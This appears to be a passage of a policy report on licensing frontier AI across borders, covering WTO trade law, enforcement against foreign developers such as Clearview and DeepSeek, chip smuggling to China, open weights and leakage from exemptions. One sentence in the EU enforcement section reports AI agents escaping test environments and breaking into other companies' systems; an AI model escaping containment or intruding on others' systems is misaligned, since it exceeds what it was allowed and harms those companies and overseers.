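It is hard to measure how much excluding Chinese carriers improved security. In late 2024 the US government said that a Chinese state-sponsored group had broken into American telecoms companies and stolen call records. The group did not need a Chinese carrier with an FCC certificate to do this. The exclusions may have closed an easier route to such data, but spies could still get it through weaknesses in domestic firms.

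### Two invented clauses under trade law

Suppose country C requires anyone who offers a frontier model to its residents to hold a licence. A domestic clause would exempt developers whose ultimate parent company is in C. An allies clause would exempt developers whose parent is in A or E, but not C's own. A developer from B would have to apply for a licence under either clause. All these countries belong to the WTO.

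GATS would probably apply if the developer from B sells access to its model over the internet, because that looks like a cross-border service. It is less clear whether GATS covers downloadable weights, since governments disagree about whether some digital products count as goods or services. Many WTO members promised in the 1990s to open their markets for computer services. C might argue that nobody was thinking of frontier AI at the time, but the United States failed to persuade the WTO that its own list of commitments from that period left out gambling.

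| GATS rule | What it requires | Domestic clause | Allies clause |
|---|---|---|---|
| Most-favoured-nation treatment | Treat like services and suppliers from every member as well as those from any other country | Passes, since all foreign developers need a licence | Fails unless another rule excuses it |
| National treatment | In markets C has promised to open, treat foreign suppliers as well as like domestic ones | Fails if C promised to open this market without reserving the right to discriminate | Passes, since C's own developers also need a licence |
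| Recognition | C may accept some countries' licences, but must give others a fair chance to qualify | Does not apply | Helps only if A and E check their developers and B can seek the same treatment |
| General exceptions | The measure serves a listed aim, such as public order or health, and does not discriminate without good reason | The licence may pass, but the exemption is hard to justify | Depends on whether developers from A and E are safer than those from B |
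| Security exception | C considers the action necessary for its essential security, in one of a few listed situations | Hard to use against friendly countries | Easier to use against a hostile country than a neutral one |

The domestic clause raises the horse-racing problem again. Even if C persuaded a WTO panel that frontier models are dangerous enough to need a licence, it would have to explain why models from its own developers are not. Its best answer would be that it already inspects those developers during training. GATS permits different procedures for domestic and foreign firms if they don't give the domestic ones a competitive advantage. C would have to prove that its procedures meet this test, so it would need records showing that its inspections are as demanding as the licence.

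The allies clause may conflict with most-favoured-nation treatment, which applies even to services that a country never promised to open, unless it listed an exemption when it joined the system. If C exempts A's developers because A's regulator has tested their models, C can rely on the recognition rule, but it must then consider evidence from B's regulator on the same basis. A trade agreement between C and A could also excuse better treatment, but it would have to cover most service sectors, so a treaty about AI alone would not qualify.

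C would probably fall back on the security exception, where the law is unsettled. The United States maintains that each country decides for itself what its security requires. WTO panels have disagreed with that view when interpreting the nearly identical exception for trade in goods. In 2019, a panel hearing Ukraine's case over Russian limits on transit held that it could check whether a war or other emergency in international relations existed. It found that one did and that Russia's measures were plausibly connected to it. In 2022, another panel rejected the American security defence of tariffs on steel and aluminium.

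On that approach, C could defend requiring a licence from B's developers if B and C were close to war. The requirement would be harder to defend if B were neutral, because an emergency involving another country is not a reason to require licences from B's developers but not A's. The domestic clause would be even harder to defend on these grounds, because it requires licences from developers in C's closest allies while exempting C's own developers.

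### Trade rules without a working appeals body

WTO members have lacked guaranteed access to a binding appeal since 11 December 2019, according to *EU Statements as Delivered at the Regular DSB Meeting* (2026) from the EEAS, the EU's diplomatic service. The Appellate Body has no judges because the United States has blocked appointments. In July 2025, the United States again refused to support a proposal to fill the posts, according to USTR's *U.S. Statements at the July 25, 2025, DSB Meeting* (2025).

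A government that loses before a WTO panel can now stop the ruling from becoming binding by appealing to a body that cannot hear the case. The United States did this after losing the steel and aluminium cases. If C were the United States, B could win its argument about AI licences and still get no WTO authority to retaliate.

The rules have more force between some other members. The EU, China, Japan and Canada belong to an interim arrangement under which arbitrators hear appeals, so China could still obtain a binding ruling on an EU licence that favoured European developers. The WTO can also authorise retaliation against the United States if a case gets past the appeal stage. The WTO (2025) reported that in December 2025 members approved EU countermeasures in a dispute over American duties on Spanish olives.

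Governments can also retaliate without the WTO's permission. When the FCC voted in October 2026 to ban Chinese laboratories from testing American electronics, Beijing warned that it would take "necessary countermeasures", The Straits Times reported. Such countermeasures may matter more to a developer than a WTO ruling. Only governments can bring WTO cases. Antigua waited almost five years from its complaint to its award, and a frontier model that needed a licence at the start of such a case would probably be obsolete by the end.

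## Can a licence be enforced against a developer abroad?

A government can enforce a licence against a foreign developer only if the developer has something within its reach, such as local revenue, staff or customers, or needs chips that the government controls. European privacy regulators fined the American company Clearview AI roughly €100 million, and the company had paid nothing by April 2025. Italy ordered the Chinese developer DeepSeek to stop processing Italians' data, but DeepSeek's website stayed online there. The United States has a stronger tool because most frontier developers want American-designed chips. However, smugglers evade the chip controls, and officials have been slow to act against companies they suspected.

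No full AI licence exists yet, so the evidence comes mainly from privacy law, the EU AI Act and US export controls, all of which are in force.

### Six means and what each requires

Suppose country C requires a licence to release a frontier model, and Tarn, the invented developer with its head office in country A, serves customers in C without one. C has six main ways to respond:

- **Fines.** C can impose a fine wherever Tarn is. To collect it, C needs Tarn's cooperation, assets in C or a foreign court willing to enforce the penalty, and courts generally refuse to enforce another country's public fines.
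- **Seizure of local assets.** Tarn must have bank accounts, property or unpaid customer bills in C.
- **Blocking.** C's law must let an authority order internet providers to cut off Tarn's service.
- **Removal from app stores and cloud services.** The companies that run them must do business in C, and must either have a legal duty to remove Tarn or choose to help.
- **Denial of chips.** C must control the supply, alone or with allies, and Tarn must be unable to get enough chips elsewhere.
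- **Pressure on local customers.** C must be able to find the businesses that use Tarn's model and have the power to punish them.

### Clearview AI and the uncollected fines

Clearview collects photographs of faces from the internet and sells searches of its database, mainly to police forces. Regulators in France, Greece, Italy and the Netherlands fined it about €100 million in total, according to noyb, an Austrian privacy organisation. The Dutch fine was the largest, at €30.5 million. The EDPB's *Dutch Supervisory Authority imposes a fine on Clearview* reports that the Dutch regulator also issued four orders to end continuing violations, with further penalties if Clearview did not comply. Solomon's *How A Shady US AI Company Dodged Fines and Defied Regulators* (2025), a joint investigation by Greek and Italian journalists, found that by April 2025 Clearview had paid none of these fines and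 apparently had not deleted the data.

Greece couldn't deliver the notice of its €20 million fine to Clearview. The regulator sent it through the foreign ministry to the Greek consulate in New York, the city where Clearview lists its legal address. A consular document from September 2024 records that no representative came to receive it. The Greek revenue authority, which would normally collect the money, told Solomon that it could not easily collect from a company with no business in the EU when no treaty provided for enforcement. Italian officials also tried to go through a consulate in New York, and the government's lawyers then advised them to hire an American law firm.

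The Greek regulator had expected this. It chose the maximum fine for its symbolic value, and an official told the journalists, "We don't expect to get the payment."

EU privacy law also required Clearview to appoint a representative in the EU, but the company never did. The AI Act similarly requires foreign developers to appoint a representative. This gives the regulator somebody to contact at a company that mostly complies, but a company that ignores every order can also ignore the requirement to appoint a representative.

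Clearview had little to lose by refusing. It says it has no customers in the EU, so European regulators can't threaten its sales there. Experts told Solomon that enforcement had worked better against Google, Amazon and Meta, which have an established presence in the EU. A developer that sells chatbot subscriptions to millions of Europeans is more like Google than Clearview, because it has European sales to lose.

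The Dutch regulator therefore turned to Clearview's Dutch users and its directors. The regulator's chairman warned that Dutch organisations using Clearview could "expect hefty fines", according to Privacy Laws & Business' *Netherlands’ DPA fines Clearview AI €30.5 million*, and it began examining whether the directors were personally liable. In Austria, noyb filed a criminal complaint against Clearview and its managers. If prosecutors took up the case and won, executives could face prison, and even a pending case might deter them from travelling to Europe. This kind of pressure can work even if the company has no European assets, as long as its managers want to visit Europe.

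### The British ruling on jurisdiction

Clearview defended itself in the United Kingdom. The Information Commissioner's Office (ICO), the privacy regulator, fined it £7.5 million in May 2022 and ordered it to stop collecting British residents' data and delete what it had. A tribunal ruled in 2023 that the ICO had no jurisdiction. The Upper Tribunal reversed this in October 2025, upholding three of the ICO's four grounds of appeal, according to the ICO's *UK Upper Tribunal hands down judgment on Clearview AI Inc* (2025).

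The case depends on a rule that British privacy law covers a foreign company if its use of data relates to monitoring the behaviour of people in the United Kingdom. Biometric Update's *Clearview AI spars with UK ICO over facial recognition as monitoring* reports that Clearview argues it only supplies a search tool and that the law covers only companies that do the monitoring themselves. The Upper Tribunal held that Clearview's processing was related to such monitoring. It also rejected the argument that the company was outside the law because it served foreign police and government agencies.

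The Court of Appeal heard Clearview's appeal from 19 to 21 October 2026, according to Rijo (2026), in *Clearview AI faces Court of Appeal test of 7.5m pound UK fine*, and no judgment is known. The campaign group Privacy International told the court that only governments can claim state immunity and that a private company does not acquire it by working for them. If Clearview wins on this point, some foreign companies could escape British privacy law because their customers are foreign governments. Lawmakers could prevent the same argument under an AI licence by stating in the statute that foreign government contracts do not exempt a developer.

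In February 2026, British Columbia's Court of Appeal reached a similar result to the Upper Tribunal's when it upheld the provincial regulator's decision against Clearview. Feltrin (2026) explains in *Beyond BC* that collecting residents' data can bring a foreign company under the province's law even after it has stopped doing business there.

These rulings settle who must obey a law but not how a regulator can collect a fine. If Clearview loses in London, the Upper Tribunal's order sends the dispute back to the lower tribunal, which must still decide whether the fine and the deletion order were justified. The regulator would then face the same problem as Greece. More than four years have passed since the fine, and frontier developers have replaced their models several times in that period.

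### DeepSeek in Italy, Germany and South Korea

Italy's privacy regulator, the Garante, questioned DeepSeek soon after its chatbot became popular in January 2025. The company replied that it did not operate in Italy and that European law did not apply to it. On 30 January the Garante ordered it to immediately stop processing Italian users' data and opened an investigation, according to Garante privacy's *Intelligenza artificiale* (2025).

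Bird & Bird's *The Garante imposes a definitive limitation* reports that DeepSeek's app had already disappeared from Apple's and Google's Italian app stores, but people could still reach the chatbot through its website. The website was still accessible weeks later, and anyone who had already downloaded the app could still use it. Longo's *Deepseek, here's how the Privacy Guarantor wants to block it (for real)* explains that the Garante wrote to an association of internet providers but did not ask them to block the site, because no Italian law gave it that power. Italian authorities can order providers to block illegal betting sites and pirated football, so the technical means existed, but parliament had not extended the power to privacy violations.

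Italy's competition regulator got further with a smaller demand. On 16 December 2025 it accepted binding commitments from DeepSeek, including permanent notices in Italian telling users to check the chatbot's answers. Mondaq's *Transparency Of Information And Generative Artificial Intelligence* reports that the company had 90 days to carry them out. DeepSeek had told the Garante eleven months earlier that it did not operate in Italy. It may have cooperated this time because a few notices were easy to add, whereas the Garante's order would have closed the service to Italians.

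In May 2025, Berlin's privacy commissioner asked DeepSeek to withdraw its German apps. In June she reported the apps to Apple and Google as illegal because they sent personal data to China without adequate protection, and asked both companies to promptly review whether to block them (Berlin Data Protection Commissioner, 2025). She used a procedure under the EU's Digital Services Act that lets people report illegal content but leaves the platform to decide what to do. Google refused to remove DeepSeek and Apple did not respond, according to Pulse-Z's *Berlin pushes back*, so the app was still available in August.

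South Korea had more success, with DeepSeek's cooperation. In February 2025 the company suspended new downloads there after admitting it had not fully considered the country's privacy rules, according to The News International's *DeepSeek under 'threat', faces growing scrutiny from government regulators*. Downloads resumed in late April, after DeepSeek revised its privacy policy.

### When a government can seize and block

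Brazil's dispute with the social network X in 2024 shows what a government can do with stronger powers. X had closed its Brazilian office and refused to obey court orders to suspend accounts. At the end of August, a Supreme Court judge ordered internet providers to block the site. He also had about 18 million reais (roughly $3 million) taken from the bank accounts of X and Starlink, a satellite internet company that X's owner, Elon Musk, also controlled. X then appointed a legal representative, complied with the orders and paid its remaining fines, and the judge restored access on 8 October.

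X gave in because it wanted its Brazilian users back and because Brazil could seize money held in the country. To reach that money, Brazil had to treat Starlink as part of the same group as X, which Starlink disputed because it had separate shareholders. A licensing law could avoid that dispute by making affiliates liable for each other's fines. Even then, a government couldn't seize anything from a group with no assets in the country.

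### The European Commission's first enforcement steps

The European Commission has been able to enforce the AI Act against developers of general-purpose models since 2 August 2026. Help Net Security's *EU begins enforcing AI Act, putting AI models under the microscope* (2026) reports that the Commission's AI Office can demand documents, test models, order corrections and issue fines. Fines can reach 3% of a developer's worldwide annual turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher. In extreme cases the Commission can also restrict a model, withdraw it from the market or recall it, according to etailment's *EU-Kommission* (2026).

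On 29 August the AI Office sent its first formal requests for information. One set asked developers about security, outside testing and how they monitor models after release. Another went to more than 30 companies that had neither published a detailed summary of their training data nor joined informal talks with the office, according to Mondaq's *The European Commission’s First Use Of EU AI Act Investigatory Powers*. The news site Arab48 reported that Chinese companies were among the recipients, but the Commission did not name them. Their responses will be better evidence than the Clearview case of whether the Act can be enforced against developers with little presence in Europe.

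The Commission sent further questions to OpenAI and Anthropic in early November, after their AI agents escaped from test environments and broke into other companies' systems. Commissioner Henna Virkkunen said both companies had reported incidents, but that the Commission lacked an overall picture and had sometimes learned of cases from the press, according to ECO's *Bruxelas volta a questionar OpenAI e Anthropic sobre incidentes com IA* (2026). She said information requests are the usual first step and formal investigations could follow.

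As of early December 2026, the Commission is not known to have fined any developer of a general-purpose model. Its enforcement powers are only four months old, and models on the market before August 2025 have until August 2027 to comply, so the lack of fines is not yet evidence of weak enforcement. The Commission is building its own secure facilities for testing advanced models, which would make it less reliant on what developers choose to report.

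American politics may affect what the Commission does next. Soares (2026), in *Brussels Gains New AI Act Enforcement Powers as Autonomous AI Tests Regulators*, reports that after the Commission announced an €890 million fine against Google under a different law in July 2026, President Trump accused the EU of "robbing" American companies and threatened that it would pay "a very big price". Despite its home government's objection to the fine, Google, which has large European revenue, changed its search results in September so that its own services no longer appeared first.

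The Commission can also act through intermediaries. When an EU ban on AI apps that create fake nude images took effect on 2 December 2026, the Commission immediately asked Google, Apple and Meta what they were doing to keep such apps off their services, according to The Brussels Times' *EU bans non-consensual AI-generated nudes amid gender violence pushback* (2026). Many of these apps come from small developers that would be hard to find, while the companies that run the app stores have European offices and much to lose.

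### How many restricted chips reach China

A government that controls chips can hurt a developer that has no local customers or assets. Chips are physical objects, so a chip that one buyer has is unavailable to others, whereas people can copy data and algorithms around the world. O'Gara, Kulp and colleagues (2025), in *Hardware-Enabled Mechanisms for Verifying Responsible AI Development*, add that a few companies, mostly in the United States and allied countries, dominate the supply.

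How well denial works depends on smuggling, which nobody can measure directly. The Center for a New American Security, a Washington think tank, estimated in June 2025 that smugglers had moved between 10,000 and several hundred thousand AI chips into China during 2024, with a median estimate of 140,000. These figures come from a model with uncertain inputs, not a count. Even the lowest estimate would equip almost five clusters the size of the 2,048-chip one behind DeepSeek's V3:

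10,000 ÷ 2,048 ≈ 4.9

The median would equip 68. But smugglers sell to many buyers, and a developer can't combine scattered chips into one large cluster, so the total overstates how much smuggling helps any single frontier developer.

In July 2025, the Financial Times concluded from sales contracts, company records and interviews that at least $1 billion worth of restricted Nvidia chips had reached China in three months, or about 25,000 chips at an assumed $40,000 each. The newspaper counted only sales it could trace, whereas the think tank also tried to estimate the hidden trade. Neither figure covers the chips that Chinese companies lawfully rented abroad, or the sales the United States has approved since January 2026.

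Restricted chips are also sold inside China, where American officials can't stop the seller. Northwestern Polytechnical University, which has close military ties, has been on the US trade blacklist since 2001. It bought two Nvidia H200 chips from a Chinese supplier in October 2026 for about $123,000, according to AI Policy Daily's *Huang resigns as Nvidia CEO* (2026), which summarises a Reuters investigation of procurement records. Two chips are far too few to train a frontier model, but the records show other universities with defence links buying or renting restricted chips in the same way.

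### Prosecutions and inspections

American prosecutors have broken up some large smuggling networks. In Operation Gatekeeper, a 2025 case, a Texas businessman admitted using his company to smuggle at least $160 million worth of H100 and H200 chips to China. Two other suspects allegedly worked with a network that sent chips to an American warehouse, where workers replaced the Nvidia labels with labels for an invented brand, "SANDKYAN", according to TechRadar's *DoJ takes down sophisticated network smuggling $160m worth of AI chips* (2025). The network could operate partly inside the United States because the chips did not need a licence until they left.

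By mid-November 2026, the US government had charged 17 people in six investigations involving billions of dollars' worth of chips, according to The Legal 500's *The Megaspeed Investigation* (2026). The Commerce Department also said its penalties for export violations of all kinds had risen eighteen-fold compared with the Biden administration. These figures come from a government defending its record and cover only the cases it caught. More prosecutions could reflect better enforcement, more smuggling or both.

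BIS has few inspectors abroad. The Center for a New American Security reported in 2023 that BIS had a single export control officer covering Southeast Asia and Australia. American officers also need the host government's permission to inspect a data centre. Singapore has cooperated, and in February 2025 charged three men with fraud over servers it suspected contained restricted Nvidia chips. The remote-access rule of November 2026 gives BIS more to check, because counting the chips in a building doesn't show who is renting them.

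O'Gara and colleagues discuss two ways to build enforcement into the chips. A chip could securely report its location, so that its owner could prove it had not gone to a forbidden buyer. Or, under offline licensing, a chip could work only with a valid digital licence, which a government or manufacturer would have to renew. This would let a government cut off a developer even after the developer had bought the chips. O'Gara and colleagues caution that both methods need protection against skilled attackers, possibly including governments, who would have physical possession of the chips. Designing and producing such chips would take years, and older chips would continue to work without a licence.

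### Megaspeed and the decision not to act

A chip control can fail because officials don't know about a diversion, or because they suspect one and choose not to act. Megaspeed, a cloud company in Singapore, is an example of both. It began in 2023 as an offshore unit of a Chinese gaming company and spent about $2 billion on Nvidia chips, according to a New York Times investigation summarised in Shilov's *Singapore company allegedly helped China smuggle $2 billion worth of Nvidia AI*. The investigation alleged that Megaspeed had made chips available to Chinese companies or sent them on to China. Megaspeed denies wrongdoing, and Nvidia denied that the company had Chinese ties.

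American officials had suspicions long before they restricted it:

- **2024:** The Commerce Department opened an investigation.
- **May 2025:** It asked Nvidia for records of direct and indirect sales to Megaspeed.
- **June 2025:** American agents and Singaporean officers inspected the company and interviewed its chief executive. Nvidia stopped selling to it the same month.
- **May, August and November 2026:** President Trump approved action against companies suspected of diverting chips, but Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick did not carry it out, according to an Axios report relayed by AI Policy Daily.
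- **23 November 2026:** The department put Megaspeed and six related companies on its Entity List, the trade blacklist.

Under the department's rule, these companies need a licence for all goods covered by US export controls, and officials will refuse it by default, according to Qazinform's *U.S. blacklists Nvidia-linked Megaspeed* (2026). But the listing came 17 months after Nvidia had cut Megaspeed off. It can stop other suppliers from selling to Megaspeed, but it does not recover the chips Megaspeed already has.

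There are legitimate reasons for some delay. By mid-November, the Justice Department had opened a criminal investigation but announced no charges, so officials may not have been able to prove a violation. But the Commerce Department didn't need that proof to list the companies. Raj reports in *Explained* that the department justified the eventual listing by the risk that they would divert chips. It had reason to suspect such a risk after the 2025 inspection, if not earlier.

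Diplomacy explains the delay better. Axios's sources said Lutnick had warned that the controls would "start a trade war with China". A department spokesperson denied one part of their account, that the Treasury secretary had confronted Lutnick over the issue. The department had also added no companies to the blacklist between October 2025 and Megaspeed's listing. It had held off on blacklisting DeepSeek and more than 100 other companies that officials had flagged as security risks, to avoid raising tensions with Beijing, according to a Reuters report carried by The Korea Times, *US blacklists Megaspeed cloud company linked to Nvidia scandal* (2026).

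More inspectors would help find hidden diversions but would not have solved this problem. MeriTalk's *Commerce, Justice Detail Megaspeed Probe; AI Chip Controls Tighten* reports that Senator Maria Cantwell accused the department of delaying despite repeated warnings. An AI licensing authority would face the same conflict if punishing a foreign developer threatened a trade agreement. If the authority then didn't enforce the licence, the developer would in effect have a jurisdictional exemption that no legislature had approved.

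### Keeping excluded users out

A government might order a foreign developer to stop serving its residents. Developers already try to block users from some countries by checking internet addresses, phone numbers, payment details and sometimes company ownership. There is little public evidence on how well these checks work, and most of it comes from the developers.

In February 2026 Anthropic accused three Chinese developers of distilling its models, using about 24,000 fraudulent accounts to exchange more than 16 million messages with them. Anthropic has a commercial interest in the accusation, and its figures include only accounts it detected. If the figures are right, its checks failed for a long time against organised users, though they may still have kept out most ordinary users.

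People in the EU could apparently reach Clearview's search tool only through a virtual private network (VPN), which makes a user appear to be in another country. Location checks also can't help a developer comply with an order based on nationality, such as the one Anthropic received in June 2026.

How much this matters depends on the purpose of the licence. A block that stops 95% of ordinary users achieves most of C's aim if C wants to protect them from bad medical advice. But if C wants to stop criminals from using a model to attack computer networks, the remaining 5% of users could include all the criminals C is worried about.

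### Published weights

Once a developer has published a model's weights, no authority can reliably recall them, because people can store copies on their own computers, modify them and pass them on without contacting the developer. In early 2023, Meta gave the weights of its LLaMA model only to approved researchers, but someone posted them publicly within about a week. Copies continued to circulate after Meta asked websites to remove them.

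The European Commission's power to recall a model is much weaker when the model's weights are openly available. The Commission could order the developer to stop distributing the weights and press hosting websites to remove their copies, which would make the model harder to find. But it could not remove copies from private computers or from servers in other countries.

Italy's order against DeepSeek concerned the personal data that DeepSeek's own service collected, not the model itself. Anyone could download the published weights and run the model without sending data to China, so a company in Milan could lawfully offer the same model as long as it protected its customers' data.

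Governments can still restrict who uses a published model in their territory. Australia, Taiwan and the Czech Republic banned DeepSeek's services from some or all government use in 2025, and in October 2026 the United States told its civilian agencies to remove DeepSeek from their systems, according to Blasting News' *USA blocca DeepSeek AI per sicurezza nazionale* (2026). Agencies and large companies will probably obey because they have auditors and something to lose, but a criminal who runs a copy at home doesn't have those reasons to comply.

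Denying chips could slow the developer's next model, but not the one it has already published. A licence for open-weight developers therefore has to take effect before release, when usually only their home governments can inspect them.

### Which developers each means reaches

| Means | Best evidence | Kind of developer it reaches |
|---|---|---|
| Fines | Clearview had paid nothing by April 2025; Google changed its search results after an EU fine | One with local revenue |
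| Seizure of local assets | Brazil took money from the accounts of X and Starlink in 2024 | One with local revenue, or with an affiliate that has it |
| Blocking | X complied after Brazil blocked it; Italy's privacy regulator had no power to block DeepSeek | One with local revenue or that wants local users; weights remain available elsewhere |
| Removal from app stores and cloud services | DeepSeek suspended downloads and changed its policy in South Korea; Google refused Berlin's request | One that depends on these services to reach users; hosts can also remove published weights, but not existing copies |
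| Denial of chips | Nvidia and later the US government cut off Megaspeed; smugglers still supply China | One that needs imported chips, including an open-weight developer planning its next model |
| Pressure on local customers | The Netherlands threatened Clearview's users with fines; several governments told staff not to use DeepSeek | One with local revenue; also limits open use of published weights by agencies and companies |

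## Do exemptions for favoured countries undermine an AI licensing regime?

An exemption for a favoured country does the most damage to a licensing regime when the exempt developers are much more dangerous than the licensed ones, or when licensed developers can easily move to the exempt country. It does little damage if the exempt country makes its own developers take similar precautions. Governments can attach conditions to an exemption to prevent the worst outcomes, but each condition leaves the favoured country with less money, trade or freedom of action.

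No government has tested any of this on frontier developers. The positions described here are proposals or arguments, and the risk calculations use invented numbers. The evidence on relocation comes from real companies, most of them start-ups that don't train frontier models.

### Four positions on whom to license

A government could require a licence from every developer that serves its market and exempt nobody. *A New Regulator for Advanced AI Systems*, by the campaign group ControlAI, comes close to this position. It would require one licence for any training run above 10²⁵ FLOP, another for data centres that can perform more than 10¹⁷ operations a second, and a third for applications that use a licensed model. The regulator could revoke licences, delete a developer's models and prosecute the developer. The proposal has no exemption by country, but it doesn't explain how a national regulator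 would deal with a foreign developer.

The best argument for licensing all developers is that a model is equally dangerous to a country's residents wherever its developer is based. A universal licence also gives developers no reason to move their head offices to exempt countries, and it spares the government from publicly ranking its allies, which caused the United States considerable trouble in 2025. However, several regulators may examine the same model, and some foreign developers have nothing the regulator can seize or block.

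The second position is to exempt developers from countries with comparable rules. In *International Governance of Civilian AI*, Trager, Harack and colleagues (2023) propose that an international body certify countries rather than firms, and that certified countries trade freely in AI. The exemption avoids examining the same model twice and gives other governments a reason to adopt rules of their own. It need not be limited to allies, since a rival with strict enough rules would also qualify. *Keep the Future Human* (2023) applies the same idea to chips. Countries that joined an agreement would hold their hardware makers to requirements at least as strong as the American ones, and would restrict exports of advanced chips to countries that stayed out.

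A government could instead require licences only from developers in rival countries. Its inspectors could then concentrate on developers whose own governments might order them to hide a danger or misuse a model, and its allies would have nothing to complain about. American rules for other technologies already work roughly this way, such as the presumption against undersea cable companies controlled by a "foreign adversary". Vice President Vance raised both concerns behind this position at the Paris AI summit in February 2025. *Mutually Assured Deregulation* (Abiri, 2025) quotes him warning that excessive regulation could kill the AI industry and that authoritarian regimes had stolen AI to strengthen their armed forces and surveillance. He did not propose a licence, but a listener who accepted both warnings might well want one that applied only to rivals. The weakness of this approach is that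 a careless developer in a friendly country escapes inspection.

The last position is not to license at all, because foreign developers will continue regardless. On this view, a licence slows the developers who obey it, lets the others get ahead, and leaves the country to defend itself against powerful foreign models with weaker models of its own. According to Abiri, supporters of a ten-year ban on state AI laws argued in 2025 that without the ban the United States would lose the AI race to China. He also quotes OpenAI's warning to the US government that March about "a Chinese Communist Party determined to overtake us by 2030". OpenAI would have gained from lighter rules, and its chief executive had proposed a licence less than two years earlier.

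Some people oppose mandatory licensing for other reasons. Ball (2025), in *A Framework for the Private Governance of Frontier Artificial Intelligence*, thinks a central regulator would adapt too slowly. He proposes that private bodies, which the government would authorise and oversee, certify developers who volunteer. In return, these developers would get protection from lawsuits over customers' misuse of their models. The scheme needs no exemption for foreign firms because joining is voluntary.

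### How much of the benefit an exemption could lose

Suppose that developers carry out 100 units of frontier training a year, where a unit is some fixed amount of computation, and that each unit carries a risk of 1. Country C introduces a licence that cuts the risk to 0.4 per unit. If the licence covers all the training, total risk falls from 100 to 40. But C exempts developers who train in country A, and 20 units move there, where the risk stays at 1:

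80 × 0.4 + 20 × 1 = 52

The licence has still removed 48 points of risk, but it would have removed 60 if no training had moved. The regime has lost a fifth of its benefit, the same as the share of training that moved.

These figures are illustrative, and the result changes a good deal with the assumptions:

| Assumption | Calculation | Total risk |
|---|---|---|
| No licence | 100 × 1 | 100 |
| Licence, and nobody moves | 100 × 0.4 | 40 |
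| 20 units move to A | 80 × 0.4 + 20 × 1 | 52 |
| Only 4 units move to A | 96 × 0.4 + 4 × 1 | 42.4 |
| 20 units move, but A's own rules cut the risk to 0.5 | 80 × 0.4 + 20 × 0.5 | 42 |
| 20 units move, and A is worse at preventing theft, so the risk doubles | 80 × 0.4 + 20 × 2 | 72 |
| 30 units were in A from the start, and nobody moves | 70 × 0.4 + 30 × 1 | 58 |

The assumptions that matter most are how much training moves and how risky it is after the move. If A's rules are nearly as good as C's, the exemption adds almost no risk even though a fifth of the training has left. If A's developers are more careless than C's were before the licence, the regime could in principle do more harm than good. With 20 units moving, this would happen once the risk in A exceeded 3.4 per unit.

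The last row shows that an exemption can reduce the benefit of a licence without any leakage. Here C loses more by exempting the developers who were always in A than it loses in the original example by letting 20 units move. But C only loses this benefit if it could have enforced its licence in A, since exempting developers who would have ignored the licence changes little.

The calculation also assumes that training moves in small amounts, but a few companies do most of it. If five developers of equal size did all the training and one left, 20 units would move.

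### Have AI developers moved because of regulation?

Companies do leave Europe, but the evidence that AI regulation drives them out is weak. The European Investment Bank's *Drivers of relocation by innovative EU startups and scaleups* (2026) is based on interviews with founders and executives from 71 companies, out of 440 contacted in digital technology, biotechnology and clean technology. Of the 71 companies, 55 had moved to the United States and 13 to the United Kingdom. The interviewees mentioned regulation, but their main reasons for moving were customers and funding.

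All 71 companies had moved only in part. Typically, a company set up an American holding company and hired a sales team there, while its researchers and engineers stayed in the EU. In some cases the American company was little more than a shell for investors and clients. A company that moved this way could qualify for an exemption based on its parent company's location without changing where it develops the technology.

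The European Investment Bank chose to interview companies that had moved, so its interviews can't show how common moving is. The bank cites an estimate that about 10% of fast-growing EU companies relocate. ITPro's *Startup founders lament 'regulatory friction' despite EU simplification efforts* reports a lower figure from the European Commission's research centre, which found that 3.3% to 4.3% of start-ups with venture capital had moved their headquarters. If training moved at about that rate, the total in the example would be near 42, not 52. The bank also cites a finding that nearly 30% of Europe's most valuable start-ups moved their headquarters between 2008 and 2021. The AI Act was not yet in force then, so many companies would probably have left without it.

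Surveys of founders give higher numbers but mix plans with actions. In one reported by ITPro, 24% of founders had moved their headquarters because of regulation or were considering it. Individual companies also give mixed reasons. In Norway, the robotics firm 1X blamed tax laws for its move to Silicon Valley, while the AI firm Cognite wanted faster growth away from Europe's regulated market, according to Computer Weekly. The Dutch communications company Bird said it was leaving because Europe was a poor environment for AI innovation. heise online's *Bird leaves EU* notes that its chief executive gave few specifics and that the company intended to keep paying taxes in the Netherlands.

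The boldest claim comes from an opinion article in Encompass, which repeats someone else's count of 136 start-ups that had left Europe completely within 18 months because of the AI Act. The article also notes that the Act had not been fully implemented by then.

The largest developers have sometimes kept models out of Europe. *Delays to Frontier AI in the EU and UK*, a study by the AI policy research organisation GovAI, covers 375 releases by Meta, Google, OpenAI and Anthropic between June 2018 and May 2026. Compared with the United States, the companies delayed or withheld 11% of releases in the EU and 7% in the United Kingdom. Of 68 such cases, the researchers tentatively attributed 56 mainly to regulation, above all data protection law. They found no strong evidence that the AI Act had caused any, but the European Commission could not yet enforce the Act's rules for these models. In the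 first five months of 2026, the companies did not delay or withhold any publicly released model in either market.

Keeping a model out of a market is different from leakage. If Tarn, the invented developer from country A, withholds a model from C, C's residents can't use it, but Tarn may still train it as before. C's licence then protects its residents from the product but not from an accident or theft during development.

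A frontier developer would also find it harder to replace its suppliers than to leave its regulator's jurisdiction. The Recursive argues that an AI company that moved to Europe would still depend on American chips and cloud services. By the same reasoning, a developer that left the United States to avoid a licence would still need American chips, and the US government could deny it permission to obtain them. A European regulator has no similar power over a company that leaves Europe.

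None of this rules out leakage at the frontier, because the figures cover head offices and product releases, not where developers rent computers for training. A developer can rent computers abroad without moving its headquarters, so this kind of leakage might never appear in the figures.

### How companies and governments respond to one another

Relocation is only one way companies can respond to a licensing requirement. Lancieri, Edelson and Bechtold describe AI regulation as a game in which each side anticipates the other's next move. Within one country, the government first decides whether to regulate. Companies then comply with the rules or evade them. If they evade them, the government either tolerates the evasion or steps up enforcement, for example by extending its law to conduct abroad. Finally, companies can leave the market. Compliance is most likely when evasion would cost more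 than obeying, or when companies fear that defiance would bring harsher rules.

Governments also compete with one another for investment, which creates four possible outcomes at the international level:

- Many countries keep their own rules and tolerate some evasion.
- Governments harmonise their rules or recognise one another's.
- One large market sets the standard, because companies find it cheaper to follow its rules everywhere than to make several versions of a product.
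- Rules diverge so far that companies must build separate products or abandon some markets.

Lancieri and colleagues expect governments to insist on their own rules for matters such as computing infrastructure and training data, though groups of allied countries might align their rules where that saved money. The published article, *AI regulation* (Lancieri, 2025), explains this forecast as the result of a trade-off. If governments let companies operate under different countries' rules, they risk companies moving to the countries with the weakest rules, but insisting on their own rules splits the market. A jurisdictional exemption accepts a greater risk of such moves in order to split the market less.

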